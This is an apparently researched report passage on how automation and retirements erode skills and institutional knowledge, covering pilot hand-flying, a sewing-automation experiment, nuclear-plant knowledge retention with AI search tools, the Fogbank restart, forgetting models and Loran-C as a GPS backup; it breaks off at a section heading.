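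The comparison groups also differed. Boeing 747s mostly fly long routes, so Casner's pilots probably resembled Haslbeck and Hoermann's less practised group, but his study had no short-haul pilots for comparison. Only two of his pilots practised without aids, so his team also had little chance of detecting a benefit from that practice. Haslbeck and Hoermann's larger sample is better evidence that hand control loses some precision, although airlines don't assign pilots to fleets at random, and short-haul and long-haul pilots may differ in ways other than practice. Their landing approach did not test navigation or fault diagnosis, so it neither supports nor weakens Casner's more worrying finding about those skills.

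Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. Their performance on all five was below the standard for an American airline pilot's licence, yet the pilots believed they were still highly skilled. Airlines may therefore fail to detect that pilots are out of practice if they rely on the pilots' own assessments.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris flew into ice crystals at 35,000 feet. The crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew needed to recognize that the speed readings were unreliable and make small, gentle corrections. Within four and a half minutes, the plane fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

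On Air France Flight 447, a co-pilot raised the nose too far, and the wings stalled. Neither of the two co-pilots at the controls called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure or recognized the stall, even though the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. French investigators attributed the excessive control movements to startle and emotional shock, made worse by a lack of training in delicate handling at high altitude, FlightGlobal reports.

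The crash shows why pilots need to be able to fly by hand, but it is weak evidence of skill decay. Neither co-pilot had been trained to fly the plane by hand at high altitude, so on that point this was closer to never-skilling. A breakdown in cooperation between the pilots and the icing of the airspeed probes also contributed. Airbus and Air France already knew that the probes could ice up and had begun modifying them, but they had not yet modified those on this aircraft, and the European regulator had decided against making the change compulsory, as AVweb notes. Occupational Health & Safety's *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training* (2012) quotes the investigators' view that the aviation community knew of the icing but misunderstood it.

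### Six weeks in a jeans factory

The studies of pilots compare people who already differed in how much they practised. *Evaluation of Manual Skill Degradation Due to Automation in Apparel Manufacturing* (2021) describes an experiment in a factory in Pakistan where researchers randomly assigned the amount of practice, which gives much better evidence of cause and effect. The experiment began with 67 young men who had never sewn for a living. Their four weeks of training included learning to attach back pockets to jeans by machine, which needs careful alignment. Seven resigned, leaving 20 in each of three groups.

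One group kept sewing pockets on manual machines. Another moved to automatic machines, where they only loaded and removed the pieces. The third switched between the two types of machine every three days or every week (the paper gives both figures). After six weeks, all three groups took a test on the manual machines. The automation group had two hours to warm up first.

| Group | Minutes per piece | Pieces per day | Right first time |
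|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 2.43 → 1.86 | 154 → 188 | 87% → 96% |
| Rotation | 2.45 → 2.36 | 152 → 150 | 89% → 87% |
| Automation | 2.42 → 2.71 | 153 → 125 | 87% → 76% |

The workers on automatic machines had become slower and less accurate. All three groups started at about 135 good pieces a day (daily output multiplied by the share that needed no rework). By the end, the manual workers were making about 180, the rotating workers 130 and the workers on automatic machines 95.

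Workers who rotated between manual and automatic machines kept nearly all of their original skill but hardly improved, while the manual group got much better. Rotation may suit a factory that wants a manual fallback, because these workers could still sew at their original speed despite spending part of their time on the automatic machines. A factory that needs experts would have to give its workers more manual work.

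More than half of the final gap in daily output between the manual and automation groups came from the manual group's improvement, and the rest from the automation group's decline. An employer who only compares workers with their own earlier scores will therefore underestimate how much automation has set them back, because those scores don't show the progress the workers would have made without it. Missing out on that progress is a mild form of never-skilling.

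The sewing workers' physical skill faded in six weeks, while Casner's pilots had kept theirs for years, probably because the sewing workers were still beginners. They had reached only about 60% of an experienced operator's output before the experiment began, whereas the pilots had once practised until the movements were automatic. Casner and colleagues warned that their findings might not hold for future pilots if airlines reduced basic flying training. The factory experiment supports that warning, although it can't show how experienced sewing workers would have fared. It also ended with the test, so nobody knows how quickly the automation group could have caught up.

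### Hand-flying as a remedy

Aviation regulators mostly recommend practice. In the safety alert *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), the US regulator, the FAA, noted a rise in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low. It also wanted airlines to cover manual flying in training and proficiency checks. A related FAA alert (2022) lists Casner's study as guidance.

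The agency's more detailed circular, *Flightpath Management* (2022), encourages pilots to occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and perhaps entire flights, with different combinations of aids switched off. The choice of aids matters because Casner and colleagues doubted that following the flight director's commands was enough to keep pilots' instrument scanning sharp.

Both documents are advice, and airlines' policies differ widely. According to EASA, the European regulator, some airlines in Europe have required full automation except during take-off and landing, while others have encouraged pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain height. American rules do require an airline pilot to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type in the past 90 days, but a pilot can meet that requirement without ever navigating by hand or diagnosing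 a false instrument reading.

Some skills are also hard to practise on passenger flights. In its 2013 alert, the FAA suggests hand-flying outside the high-altitude airspace where planes fly with reduced vertical spacing. That rules out 35,000 feet, where the Air France crew lost control, so pilots have to learn high-altitude handling in a simulator.

There is reasonable evidence that practice preserves skill, but little evidence that these policies have preserved it. Recent flying predicted pilots' precision in Haslbeck and Hoermann's study, and rotation worked in the jeans factory. But nobody seems to have assigned some pilots to more hand-flying and then compared their skills with those of other pilots. Gan and Gan report that in 2016 the US transport department's inspector general found that the FAA lacked a good way to know how often pilots flew by hand, so it is hard to say whether the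 2013 advice changed anything.

The content of practice may matter more than the number of hours. Seven of Casner's 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings during refresher training, yet they did no better than the others when instruments failed. The researchers suggested that airlines may rehearse a few familiar failures, which would not prepare pilots for an unfamiliar one. They thought computer-based simulators could help maintain the mental skills. They also suggested that pilots follow the automation more actively, but doubted whether people can stay attentive to a system that rarely fails.

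Haslbeck and Hoermann proposed moving pilots between short-haul and long-haul flying more often. This resembles the factory's rotation and has the advantage of making practice part of normal work.

### Why flying can be safer while pilots get rusty

Some loss of manual skill may be acceptable if automation makes flying safer, and regulators say it has. EASA (2013) credited automation with a substantial improvement in safety, and the FAA made a similar point in the same alert that warned about lost skill. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory for airlines in the Americas, cites an industry survey that found better accuracy and reliability but weaker manual skills among many pilots.

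Automation can make flying safer overall even if it weakens pilots' manual skills, because it prevents many routine errors, while lost skill matters only in the rare cases when the crew has to take over. Suppose that flying entirely by hand would cause ten accidents in ten million flights, and that automation prevents all ten but leaves crews with 100 difficult takeovers. If well-practised crews mishandle 1% of these takeovers and out-of-practice crews mishandle 4%, the lack of practice raises the number of accidents from one to four.

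Passengers are still much safer than without automation, and the loss of skill would cancel the whole benefit only if crews mishandled 10% of takeovers. But three of the four accidents were avoidable. Airlines can keep the automation and decide how much hand-flying practice to pay for. In this example, practice is worthwhile as long as it causes fewer than three accidents itself, which is a good reason to do it in quiet conditions or in a simulator.

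## Keeping the knowledge of retiring workers in utilities and nuclear plants

A pilot who is out of practice can go back to a simulator, but when experienced workers leave for good, their employer loses any knowledge they had not passed on, including most of their tacit knowledge. In 2002, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the US government, set up a scheme to identify such knowledge before workers left. Nuclear companies in several countries have since adopted or studied the scheme, and some are now adding AI tools that search old records.

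### How many people are leaving

The U.S. Department of Energy counted 67,900 nuclear workers in 2024, almost the same as in 2023. Workers in American nuclear generation are older on average than other energy workers, and many will probably retire within a decade, according to World Nuclear News' *US nuclear workforce continues to grow, report finds*. In Britain, one in three nuclear workers is nearing retirement, according to FE Week's *Nuclear needs people power* (2026), an article promoting a new skills plan. T&D World's *Addressing the Utility Workforce Crisis* reports that more than half of workers across all types of American utilities are 45 or older.

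The industry also hopes to grow. NCEA (2026), an American energy research group, projects in its middle scenario that direct nuclear employment will rise from about 52,900 in 2025 to just over 66,000 in 2031. Even without growth, American plants need to hire and train about 4,000 people a year, according to Idaho National Laboratory (2024). That is about one new hire a year for every 13 current workers, so experienced staff will have a lot of teaching to do before they leave.

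Retirement is only part of the problem. In a survey of 41 utilities, more than 7% of employees left in 2022 for other reasons, while retirement rates held steady, according to NRECA's *Energy Sector Job Turnover Remains High Amid Skills Shortage*. In the same survey programme, 56% of American energy workers had less than ten years' service, the American Public Power Association reports. Much of the feared turnover has therefore already happened.

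*Approach of TVA nuclear to retaining critical knowledge in an ageing workforce* (2006) puts the average age of TVA's nuclear staff in the late 1990s at nearly 47 and their average retirement age at 55. About 35% of them retired over the next several years, and the company expected another 35% to become eligible within five more. TVA's nuclear plants are still running. A wave of retirements doesn't have to stop a plant, because newcomers learn the everyday work by doing it alongside older colleagues, but they can't learn how to restart a plant this way unless a restart happens while both are there.

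### Why plants depend on a few people's memories

Companies built most of today's nuclear plants in the 1970s and 1980s and then hired relatively few people, so much of the original workforce reached retirement at about the same time. Nuclear Engineering International notes that many owners now want to run these plants for 50 years or longer, which is more than a working life. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, puts the full life of a plant, from design to dismantling, at 100 years or more. Different people work at each stage, and the engineers who first started a reactor may have left decades before someone wants to ask them about a fault.

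Plants also differ, even when they share a basic design. Each has its own modifications, awkward valves and suppliers, so an experienced recruit from another site still has a lot to learn.

Knowledge of rare events is even harder to keep. If a plant last restarted from a blackout more than ten years ago and its staff turn over at the American average, more than half of its current workers were not there. The others may have been in different jobs at the time. Perhaps two or three people on the site remember what went wrong and what they did about it.

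Records don't always outlast the workers. Plants that began with paper records have moved to computers, and old files become useless if nobody has the hardware or software to open them. The accountants in Finland were lucky that they could still open theirs.

### The TVA method

The IAEA's *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations* (2017) describes the method in three steps: score each employee, make plans for those with the highest scores, and review progress at least once a year.

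In the first step, each worker gets two scores, one based on how soon they are likely to leave and the other on how hard it would be to replace what they know.

| Score | Expected departure | Knowledge and skills |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | This year or next | Critical, unique and unwritten; 3–5 years to train a successor; nobody ready |
| 4 | Third year from now | Critical, with some documents or some overlap with other sites; 2–4 years to train |
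| 3 | Fourth year | Important, but colleagues or documents can supply it; 1–2 years to train |
| 2 | Fifth year | Clear procedures and good courses exist; less than a year to train |
| 1 | Sixth year or later | Common skills that new recruits already have |

Managers multiply the two scores. If the product is 20 to 25, they act immediately, with a written plan and due dates. If it is 16 to 19, they work out when to recruit a replacement and how that person will shadow the current employee. If it is 10 to 15, they prepare through recruitment and training, and if it is lower, they decide whether the post will need filling.

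Department heads tend to give their best performers a 5 for unique knowledge, so the IAEA wants the whole management team to review the scores. A mediocre electrician who is the only person able to repair an old switchboard should score higher than a brilliant one whose skills are common.

Multiplying the scores gives too late a warning about the knowledge the method is mainly meant to protect. Someone with unique knowledge who will leave in the fourth year scores 15, below the urgent band. A year later the score rises to 20, but a successor needs three to five years of training and the expert will probably be gone in three or less. The IAEA partly corrects for this by recommending a plan for anyone who scores 5 for unique knowledge, whatever their leaving date. This also helps with people who resign at 40, who would be near the bottom of a list sorted by retirement date.

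The agency adds a second check for whole departments, in which managers compare the number of people who have each skill with the number they need. In its example, a team of five has enough people today in four of its five fields. Three of the five people are about to leave, which will leave the team short in three of those four fields. The team needs three people with the fifth skill, instrumentation and control, but has none. Scoring individuals would miss that gap because it only covers skills that someone on the team already has.

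### A restart specialist with ten months left

Suppose a hydro station has one engineer who knows how to start it without power from the grid, and she will retire in ten months. She scores 5 for her leaving date. She scores another 5 for her knowledge, because it is critical, she has written little of it down and nobody else has it. Multiplied together, the scores give 25, the highest possible.

A trained interviewer then goes through a questionnaire with her. The interviewer asks what she would tell her replacement if she had only one day left, and what she had to learn the hard way. Other questions cover the equipment she tests, where the spare parts are, whom she calls for a quick decision, and how she recognizes patterns, including shortcuts she uses to diagnose a fault. She might mention that one valve sticks in cold weather and that she opens it by hand before trying to start the turbine.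 The interviewer only lists these items at this stage, and she and her manager decide later which ones need a full description.

Her manager gives each important item an owner and a deadline. A successor should start at once, watch her run the next test start, and then run the following one while she watches. Overlapping for all ten months would cost the station a little less than one extra annual salary. The IAEA puts the cost of replacing a key expert at one to two years' salary, so the overlap is not obviously expensive.

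But ten months is well short of the three to five years that the top score implies, so the station would be wise to agree a contract that lets her return for tests and emergencies. It should also train two people if it can. A lone successor, aged 35 and planning to stay, would score 5 for unique knowledge and 1 for leaving date. Multiplied together, these give 5, which is near the bottom of the list, although the station would depend on one person as much as before.

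### What each response can pass on

The IAEA lists 19 ways to collect, transfer or store knowledge. The table groups the main ones by the kind of knowledge they are likely to pass on, and adds changes to the job itself.

| Response | What it carries well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews and written guides | Facts, contacts, locations, known faults | Misses what the expert cannot explain |
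| Video of the task | Movements, sequence, sounds | Shows only what happened that day |
| Shadowing and mentoring | Judgement and knack in frequent work | Rare events may not occur in time |
| Double staffing | The same, with time for the successor to practise | Costs a second salary |
| Simulators and walk-throughs | Decisions and teamwork in rare events | Limited to faults somebody thought of |
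| Rehiring retirees | Nearly everything, for a while | Ends with their health or willingness |
| Redesigning the job | Nothing, but less knowledge is needed | Costs money and can introduce new faults |

Interviewing retiring workers is the cheapest response, but also the most limited if, as Polanyi argued, people know more than they can tell. Interviews are still the right way to learn specific facts, such as which valve sticks. Shadowing passes on more but leaves no record, so the plant loses the knowledge again when the successor leaves. The IAEA advises combining such methods with one that produces a record.

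For learning restart work, a simulator or a real test seems more useful than months of shadowing a specialist. In a year without a blackout or a test, the trainee will mostly learn the specialist's routine work.

Rehiring retirees works best as an arrangement made in advance. After its cyberattack, Norsk Hydro had to rely on its pensioners' goodwill.

Redesign deserves more attention than it gets. If a plant replaces a machine that only one engineer understands, it no longer needs to capture her knowledge of it. The TVA scheme allows for this, since its plans can include adapting to a loss of knowledge as well as preventing it. However, the new machine may bring automation that nobody can work without.

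All of these methods depend on experts being willing to share what they know. Some are proud to be asked, others fear losing their status or their job once a colleague can do the same work, and a few believe they know nothing worth recording.

### Whether these programmes work

Evidence that the method works is limited. The IAEA says that TVA used it successfully at all three of its nuclear plants and its head office, and that organizations including the American nuclear regulator and Ontario Power Generation studied it. Eskom, South Africa's power company, uses similar scores for retirement and importance in its *Nuclear Engineering Knowledge Management Standard* (2024). These examples show that managers find the method practical, but not that a plant with the programme copes better after its experts leave than one without it.

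The IAEA calls implementation "often a weak point". It suggests counting things such as interviews, reports and visits to the knowledge database, and gives the completion of more than 80% of retention plans as an example of success. A plant could reach that figure even if no one ever opened the interview transcripts. Counting database visits would show whether anyone had opened them, but not whether the reader could then do the work. A better measure would be whether the successor can complete the task without prompting from the expert, and can still do it a year later.

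Archives can fail because people can't find things in them. *AI-Assisted Knowledge Access for Legacy Enterprise Asset Management in Energy Operations* (Mercier, de Costa and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers at Ontario Power Generation had manuals, procedures and database descriptions for the company's old work-management software, but spent too long searching them. In a test with nine people, the typical task took 14 minutes, and about four in ten attempts ended with the person asking an expert for help. Some of the written procedures no longer matched the way people worked. Experts, who needed the archive least, worked quickly because they had memorized the codes for each screen.

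There is better evidence on interviews, though from a very different job. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, asked people with no experience of teaching mathematics to reply to pupils' mistakes. Each group had about 90 people, and an AI model scored their replies from 0 to 10. Those without guidance scored 0.84 points lower than expert teachers. Those given three steps that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing four experts scored 0.43 points lower than the teachers.

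A third group used steps that GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, had derived from 320 tutoring exchanges that included experts' replies. This group scored about as well as the experts. The result supports Polanyi, since the experts' replies seem to have contained something that was absent from the interviews.

The result is less encouraging for power stations than it first appears. Compared with the interview guidance, the method mainly made the replies more caring, with no clear difference in usefulness. It also needs hundreds of examples. A grid company may have thousands of records of routine switching but only one or two of real restarts, for which it most needs the experts' knowledge. GPT-4o did about as well as the interviews even without examples, presumably because its training data included so much about teaching. That data will have included much less about a particular station's valves.

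### AI that searches and records

Most of the AI tools now in use at American nuclear plants search documents. The first was at Diablo Canyon in California, according to The Markup (2025). A local start-up, Atomic Canyon, supplied the system, which runs on eight Nvidia processors at the plant. In August 2026, after a six-month pilot, the company launched an assistant called NIVA for the whole American fleet. NIVA uses regulations, industry standards and technical reports to answer questions, and finds accounts of similar problems at other plants, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. A separate product searches a plant's own procedures and maintenance history, which would hold most of the site-specific knowledge.

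Companies have offered AI tools to nearly all of the country's 94 reactors this year, and most have accepted, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The tools advise people and have no part in running the plants. Atomic Canyon's founder told Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) that the aim was to help workers do more, never to replace them.

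Search tools can save time. At Ontario Power Generation, an AI assistant cut the time for a typical task from 14.2 minutes to 8.3. Seven of the nine participants finished without calling an expert, compared with five before, a difference that could easily be chance. Newer staff gained the most. Mercier and colleagues, who work for the company or with it, present these results as a pilot.

Fewer calls to experts would free up their scarce time, but newcomers also get to know the experts and hear the stories behind a procedure through those calls. A company that brings in an assistant to reduce these calls when its experts are about to retire might also want to arrange more mentoring.

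Searching existing documents cannot recover knowledge that nobody wrote down, so a few projects try to record it. *Expert Mind (2026)* proposes a system for the energy industry that would capture experts' knowledge in several media and let successors question it in conversation. The paper also proposes a way to measure how faithful the answers are, which most retention programmes lack. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts (2025)*, an AI agent questioned simulated employees and recovered 94.9% of the information it sought, often without reaching the person it came from. However, the information consisted of descriptions of database tables, which people can put into words fairly easily. Real employees also forget, are sometimes away and may not want to answer.

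Other companies are adding AI to training. Nuclearn, which sells document tools to nuclear plants, is working with GSE Solutions to build AI into operators' simulators, according to Halldale Group's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators*. This could help crews prepare for rare events if it lets them practise handling a wider range of faults, since practice can teach skills that a document search can't.

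### When the power is off

The case for storing expert knowledge in an AI system is that often it would not be passed on any other way. Many experts will retire without training a successor, and a searchable record of their interviews and old fault reports is much more useful than a box of papers. Workers on every shift can ask the system as many questions as they need. For planned maintenance or an unusual reading during normal operation, it may preserve a good part of the knowledge the plant would otherwise lose.

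A system that stores restoration knowledge may be unavailable during a blackout or cyberattack. It needs electricity, working servers, a network and a way for staff to log in. If it runs in a distant data centre, it also needs an outside connection, and in Spain some power plants lost even their telephones. If the knowledge is kept only in that system, the event that makes staff need it can also cut off their access to it, which is a common-cause failure.

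Installing the system on site removes some of these risks. Diablo Canyon's eight processors and their server probably need no more than about 10 kW, which a small generator could supply. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Atomic Canyon's platform searches a plant's private servers, so plant data need not leave the site. But Norsk Hydro and Ireland's health service each shut down their own networks to contain an attack, and an assistant on the same network would have gone down too.

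Well before an emergency, and at little expense, engineers can have the AI search decades of fault reports for everything that went wrong during restarts, check the results with the retiring specialist, and turn them into a short procedure. They can then print the procedure and keep it beside the equipment, as the sales manager in Lichtervelde did with his order book. The crew should practise from the printed copy with the AI switched off, because otherwise they won't find out which steps they had been looking up.

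## Fogbank: a weapons material the United States had to learn to make again

A written procedure can be accurate and still leave out something essential that its writers did not know mattered. This happened with Fogbank, the code name for a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. The government stopped making it around 1990 and decided in 2000 to make more. Engineers rebuilt the process from old records, but the product had problems that they did not solve until 2008. Automation had not replaced this work, but a manual fallback can also go unused for years before people suddenly need it.

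### Starting again at Y-12

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American nuclear weapons, wanted Fogbank for refurbishing the W76, a warhead carried on submarine missiles. By then, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors, nearly all the staff who understood production had retired or left. The government had kept few records of the process in the 1980s, and it had dismantled the factory at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, except for a pilot plant that made small amounts for tests.

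NNSA knew all this in 2000 and ranked Fogbank among the programme's biggest risks. It planned to build a new plant early enough to leave two years for practice, to experiment in the pilot plant in the meantime, and to look for a substitute that would be easier to make.

The new plant opened about a year after its target date of March 2005, which halved the time for practice. It was Y-12's first manufacturing plant in 30 years, so the site was out of practice at building plants as well as at making Fogbank. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments. NNSA and the contractor also disagreed about safety rules, and the manager of the W76 programme had no authority over the construction.

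Work in the pilot plant stopped in 2003, when NNSA moved the money to other warheads. It resumed on a smaller scale in 2004, and engineers learned that certain techniques greatly affected quality.

NNSA dropped the substitute almost immediately, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. Yet in its own review of an earlier warhead programme, it had warned against assuming that past success could be repeated. Better reasons for the decision were that the Navy preferred a material with a record in nuclear tests, and that computer simulations could not yet show that a substitute would behave the same way.

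In March 2007, six months before the first refurbished warhead was due, NNSA found problems in the final batches of Fogbank. It made the material a priority for all its laboratories and factories, in an effort called "Code Blue", but still missed the deadline.

### The impurity

Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, published the explanation in a 2009 article, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which quotes it, reports that the new process made a purer material than the old one, but Fogbank needed one of the old impurities to work as intended. The original team had never known this, so they had not recorded the impurity as a requirement or controlled it. Engineers then changed the new process so that the product was as impure as before.

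The original Fogbank workers did not know, even tacitly, that the impurity was needed. Their materials and methods happened to supply it, and they would have kept getting the right result for as long as nobody changed anything. Even a complete record of everything they did and knew would therefore not have shown that the impurity had to be kept, and neither would interviews with retiring staff, of the kind that nuclear plants now hold. Better records would surely still have saved time, since NNSA had so few.

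The Quarantine power station in South Australia failed for a similar reason. Its usual test raised the voltage gradually, and its staff did not realize that the plant succeeded only because of this.

An organization can partly protect itself by keeping samples of the old product and its ingredients, so that a later team can look for differences nobody thought to write down. It can also repeat the old process exactly before improving it, if modern safety rules allow it. Either way, it can test the result in the finished product early. More work in the pilot plant might have exposed the problem years sooner, but only if the engineers had used the new, cleaner process there.

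### What it cost, and whether forgetting was to blame

NNSA produced the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late. The delay and the production problems added $69 million to the cost, according to GAO. Of this, $22 million went to fixing Fogbank production, $23 million to developing a substitute after all, and $24 million to keeping Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles the warheads, on standby for a year and its technicians in practice. Some sources give a total of $92 million, but that counts the $23 million twice. The Navy had to replace ageing parts in its old warheads while it waited.

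GAO put most of the blame on management, and noted that the plant's one-year delay matched the programme's almost exactly. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reprints the agency's defence, in which NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe or forgotten how to make Fogbank. NNSA said it had faced the usual difficulties of building a complex production line from scratch, made worse by retirements.

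That is hard to reconcile with the title of the Los Alamos article. NNSA may be right in the narrow sense that it still had a recipe, but for a while it could not make usable Fogbank from it. The management failures were also real. If the plant had opened on time, engineers would probably have discovered the problem about a year earlier and might have met the deadline. But they needed those two years of practice only because the government had lost the ability to make Fogbank.

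Most people who argued about Fogbank had a stake in the answer. Some supporters of a new warhead design cited the trouble as a reason to stop refurbishing old warheads. *Curating the Stockpile*, by the pro-disarmament group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, replies that NNSA only had to give Fogbank production "some emphasis". This understates the difficulty, since NNSA missed its deadline even though the work was a top priority. Still, NNSA was making good Fogbank by the spring of 2008, about a year after it found the fault, which supports the group's broader view that the old warheads could be maintained.

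The government may have been right to close the old factory. If a small production line had cost $5 million a year, running it from 1990 to 2005 would have cost $75 million, slightly more than the overrun. But the overrun excludes the cost of the new plant, so the full comparison is probably less favourable to closing. The overrun was also a small part of a programme that NNSA then expected to cost about $3.1 billion. The more avoidable mistake was to set a tight schedule for the restart and then cut the experiments that might have revealed what was missing.

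The same question has come up with explosives. According to The War Zone, a GAO director told Congress in 2020 that future warheads would need some explosives that NNSA had not made on a large scale since 1993.

### Can a country forget how to build the bomb?

Thirteen years before the new Fogbank worked, MacKenzie and Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh argued in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995) that nuclear weapons could be "uninvented". They accepted that the physics would survive in textbooks, but argued that designing and building a weapon also takes tacit knowledge, which is lost if the people who have it die without training successors. A later generation would then have to repeat something like the original process of invention.

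Their best evidence is that copying a bomb was hard. In June 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist spying for the Soviet Union, handed over a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet physicists were excellent and had Stalin's full support, yet they took four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the Americans took to build the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though several of its scientists had worked on the first bomb.

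MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers, who insisted that their computer programs, some up to a million lines long, did not remove the need for human judgement. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling.

The copying cases show that a good description was not enough, but they can't show how much the missing skills delayed the work, because both countries also had to produce their own plutonium. That took the Soviet Union a massive effort after a devastating war. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged that somebody willing to take short cuts might put together a crude weapon fairly quickly.

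American laboratories have also adapted better than might be expected given their shrinking number of designers. They now certify weapons without nuclear tests. In 2000 simulations were too weak to judge a substitute for Fogbank, but by 2007 they were good enough to help develop one. Computer models have made up for some of the lost practice, although people still have to judge whether to trust the results.

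*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons programme. The country also has to give up the materials and institutions, and people have to stop seeing the weapons as valuable. On this view, a country that lost its designers but kept its laboratories and still wanted a bomb would eventually train new designers.

Fogbank fits both sides of this argument. The United States lost a skill through disuse, as MacKenzie and Spinardi would have expected. It regained the skill within eight years because it still had money, laboratories, a pilot plant and old warheads containing the original material. A country that had really disarmed would have much less to work from. When an organization has to go back to running a system by hand, how long it takes to recover the skill matters more than whether recovery is possible, and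 few organizations could wait eight years.

### Putting a number on forgetting

Economists call the decline of what an organization can do, through staff turnover, disuse or lost records, organizational forgetting. Their standard model is one line long:

K(t) = λK(t − 1) + q(t)

K is the organization's accumulated experience, counted in units produced. Each month, K equals a share λ of the previous month's K plus q, the month's new output. If λ is 1, the organization forgets nothing, and K is the total number of units made so far. Researchers estimate λ by finding the value that best explains how many hours of labour each unit took.

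*The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) estimated that the American yards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships of the Second World War, kept only about 75% of their experience from one month to the next. *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) studied Lockheed's TriStar, a wide-body airliner. Lockheed cut production sharply in the mid-1970s, and the labour needed for each plane went up, which a model without forgetting can't easily explain. Benkard estimated that Lockheed kept about 96% of its experience each month.

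If 96% of experience is retained each month, about 61% (0.96¹²) is left after an idle year. The table compares this with the shipyard estimate and with a hypothetical, very stable organization that keeps 99% a month. The last column is based on a common rule of thumb for aircraft, that every doubling of experience cuts the labour per unit by 20%.

| Kept each month | Left after 1 idle year | Left after 5 idle years | Extra labour per unit after 1 idle year |
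|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (Liberty ships) | 3% | Almost none | About 200% |
| 96% (TriStar) | 61% | 9% | 17% |
| 99% (hypothetical) | 89% | 55% | 4% |

Losing 39% of its experience would therefore make a TriStar factory only 17% less efficient by this measure, because workers learn much less from the last units they build than from the first. The shipyard figure is alarming if it is right, but Thompson (2007) re-examined the Liberty ship data in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* and found much slower forgetting.

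The model can also be applied to drills by counting each drill as one unit of output. If a crew retains 96% of its experience each month and drills once a year, it never has more than about 2.6 drills' worth of experience, even after 20 years, because it forgets almost as much between drills as each one adds. With a drill every three years, the interval the European panel proposed for joint grid exercises, the crew has 1.3 drills' worth just after a drill and 0.3 just before the next.

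Those figures are only an illustration, since the estimates come from factories that were busy nearly all the time. Researchers inferred the rate of forgetting from rises and falls in production, and nobody knows whether it stays the same through ten years of no production. Wartime shipyards also had very high staff turnover, so a small team that stays together at a power station for 20 years would probably forget more slowly. But that team might lose half its experience in a day if one of its two specialists resigned.

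The model also assumes that lost experience is gone for good, so a factory has to rebuild it unit by unit. People usually relearn faster than they first learned, as Swift did with typing, and a team with good notes should too. The model therefore probably overstates how hard it would be to restore a fallback whose staff are still there.

A curve fitted to hours of labour may be far too optimistic about other losses. Shipyards and aircraft factories that lose experience become slower but still deliver ships and planes, and the estimates measure only that loss of efficiency. An emergency skill can fail completely because one piece is missing. In March 2007, NNSA had a new plant, a trained workforce and nearly all of the right process, but it could not make usable Fogbank. The curve could not have predicted this failure, because K falls smoothly and has no term for a single fact that the whole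 process depends on.

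## Independent backups that were shut down: Loran-C, radio beacons and copper phone lines

The United States dismantled its Fogbank factory when it had no plans to make more of the material. Governments and phone companies have similarly closed navigation and telephone networks because newer systems did the job better and few people still used the old ones. But some of the old networks were the best available backup for the new ones.

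### Why an old system can be a good backup

GPS and other satellite navigation systems supply precise time as well as position, and mobile networks, stock exchanges and power grids rely on the time signal. A GPS satellite transmits with about 50 watts from roughly 20,000 km away, so its signal is very faint at ground level. A cheap jammer can drown it out nearby, and a "spoofer" can broadcast a false signal that gives receivers the wrong position or time. Satellite faults and solar storms can also interrupt the signal.

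The US Coast Guard's Loran-C network, which dated from 1957, sent out radio pulses at known times from ground stations hundreds of miles apart. A ship's receiver compared when the pulses arrived. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so if one station's pulse took ten microseconds longer to reach the ship than another's, the ship was 3 km further from the first station than from the second. All the places that fit that difference lie on a curve. A second pair of stations gave a second curve, and the ship was where the two crossed.

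Modern Loran stations transmit at 100 kHz with one to four megawatts of power, according to *UK Armed Forces better protected with new jamming-proof navigation tech* (2026) by RNTF, an American group that campaigns for backups to GPS. If Loran and GPS signals both spread out evenly, the signal from a one-megawatt Loran station 1,000 km away would be about eight million times as strong as the signal from a GPS satellite. The real ratio is smaller, because satellites aim their signals at the Earth and the ground absorbs some of Loran's, but still enormous. Loran's waves are also 3 km long, so a jammer would need a huge aerial, which would be easy to find.

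Most of the things that stop GPS leave Loran working. For a backup, this independence matters more than overall reliability, because people need a backup only when the main system has failed. Suppose that 70% of GPS failures in some area come from jamming that also blocks Galileo, Europe's satellite system, and that Galileo otherwise works nearly all the time. Galileo would then work during only about 30% of GPS failures. A ground network that is down 5% of the time for unrelated reasons would work during 95% of them. Galileo is still a good backup for a fault in the GPS satellites themselves.

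### Why the United States ended Loran-C

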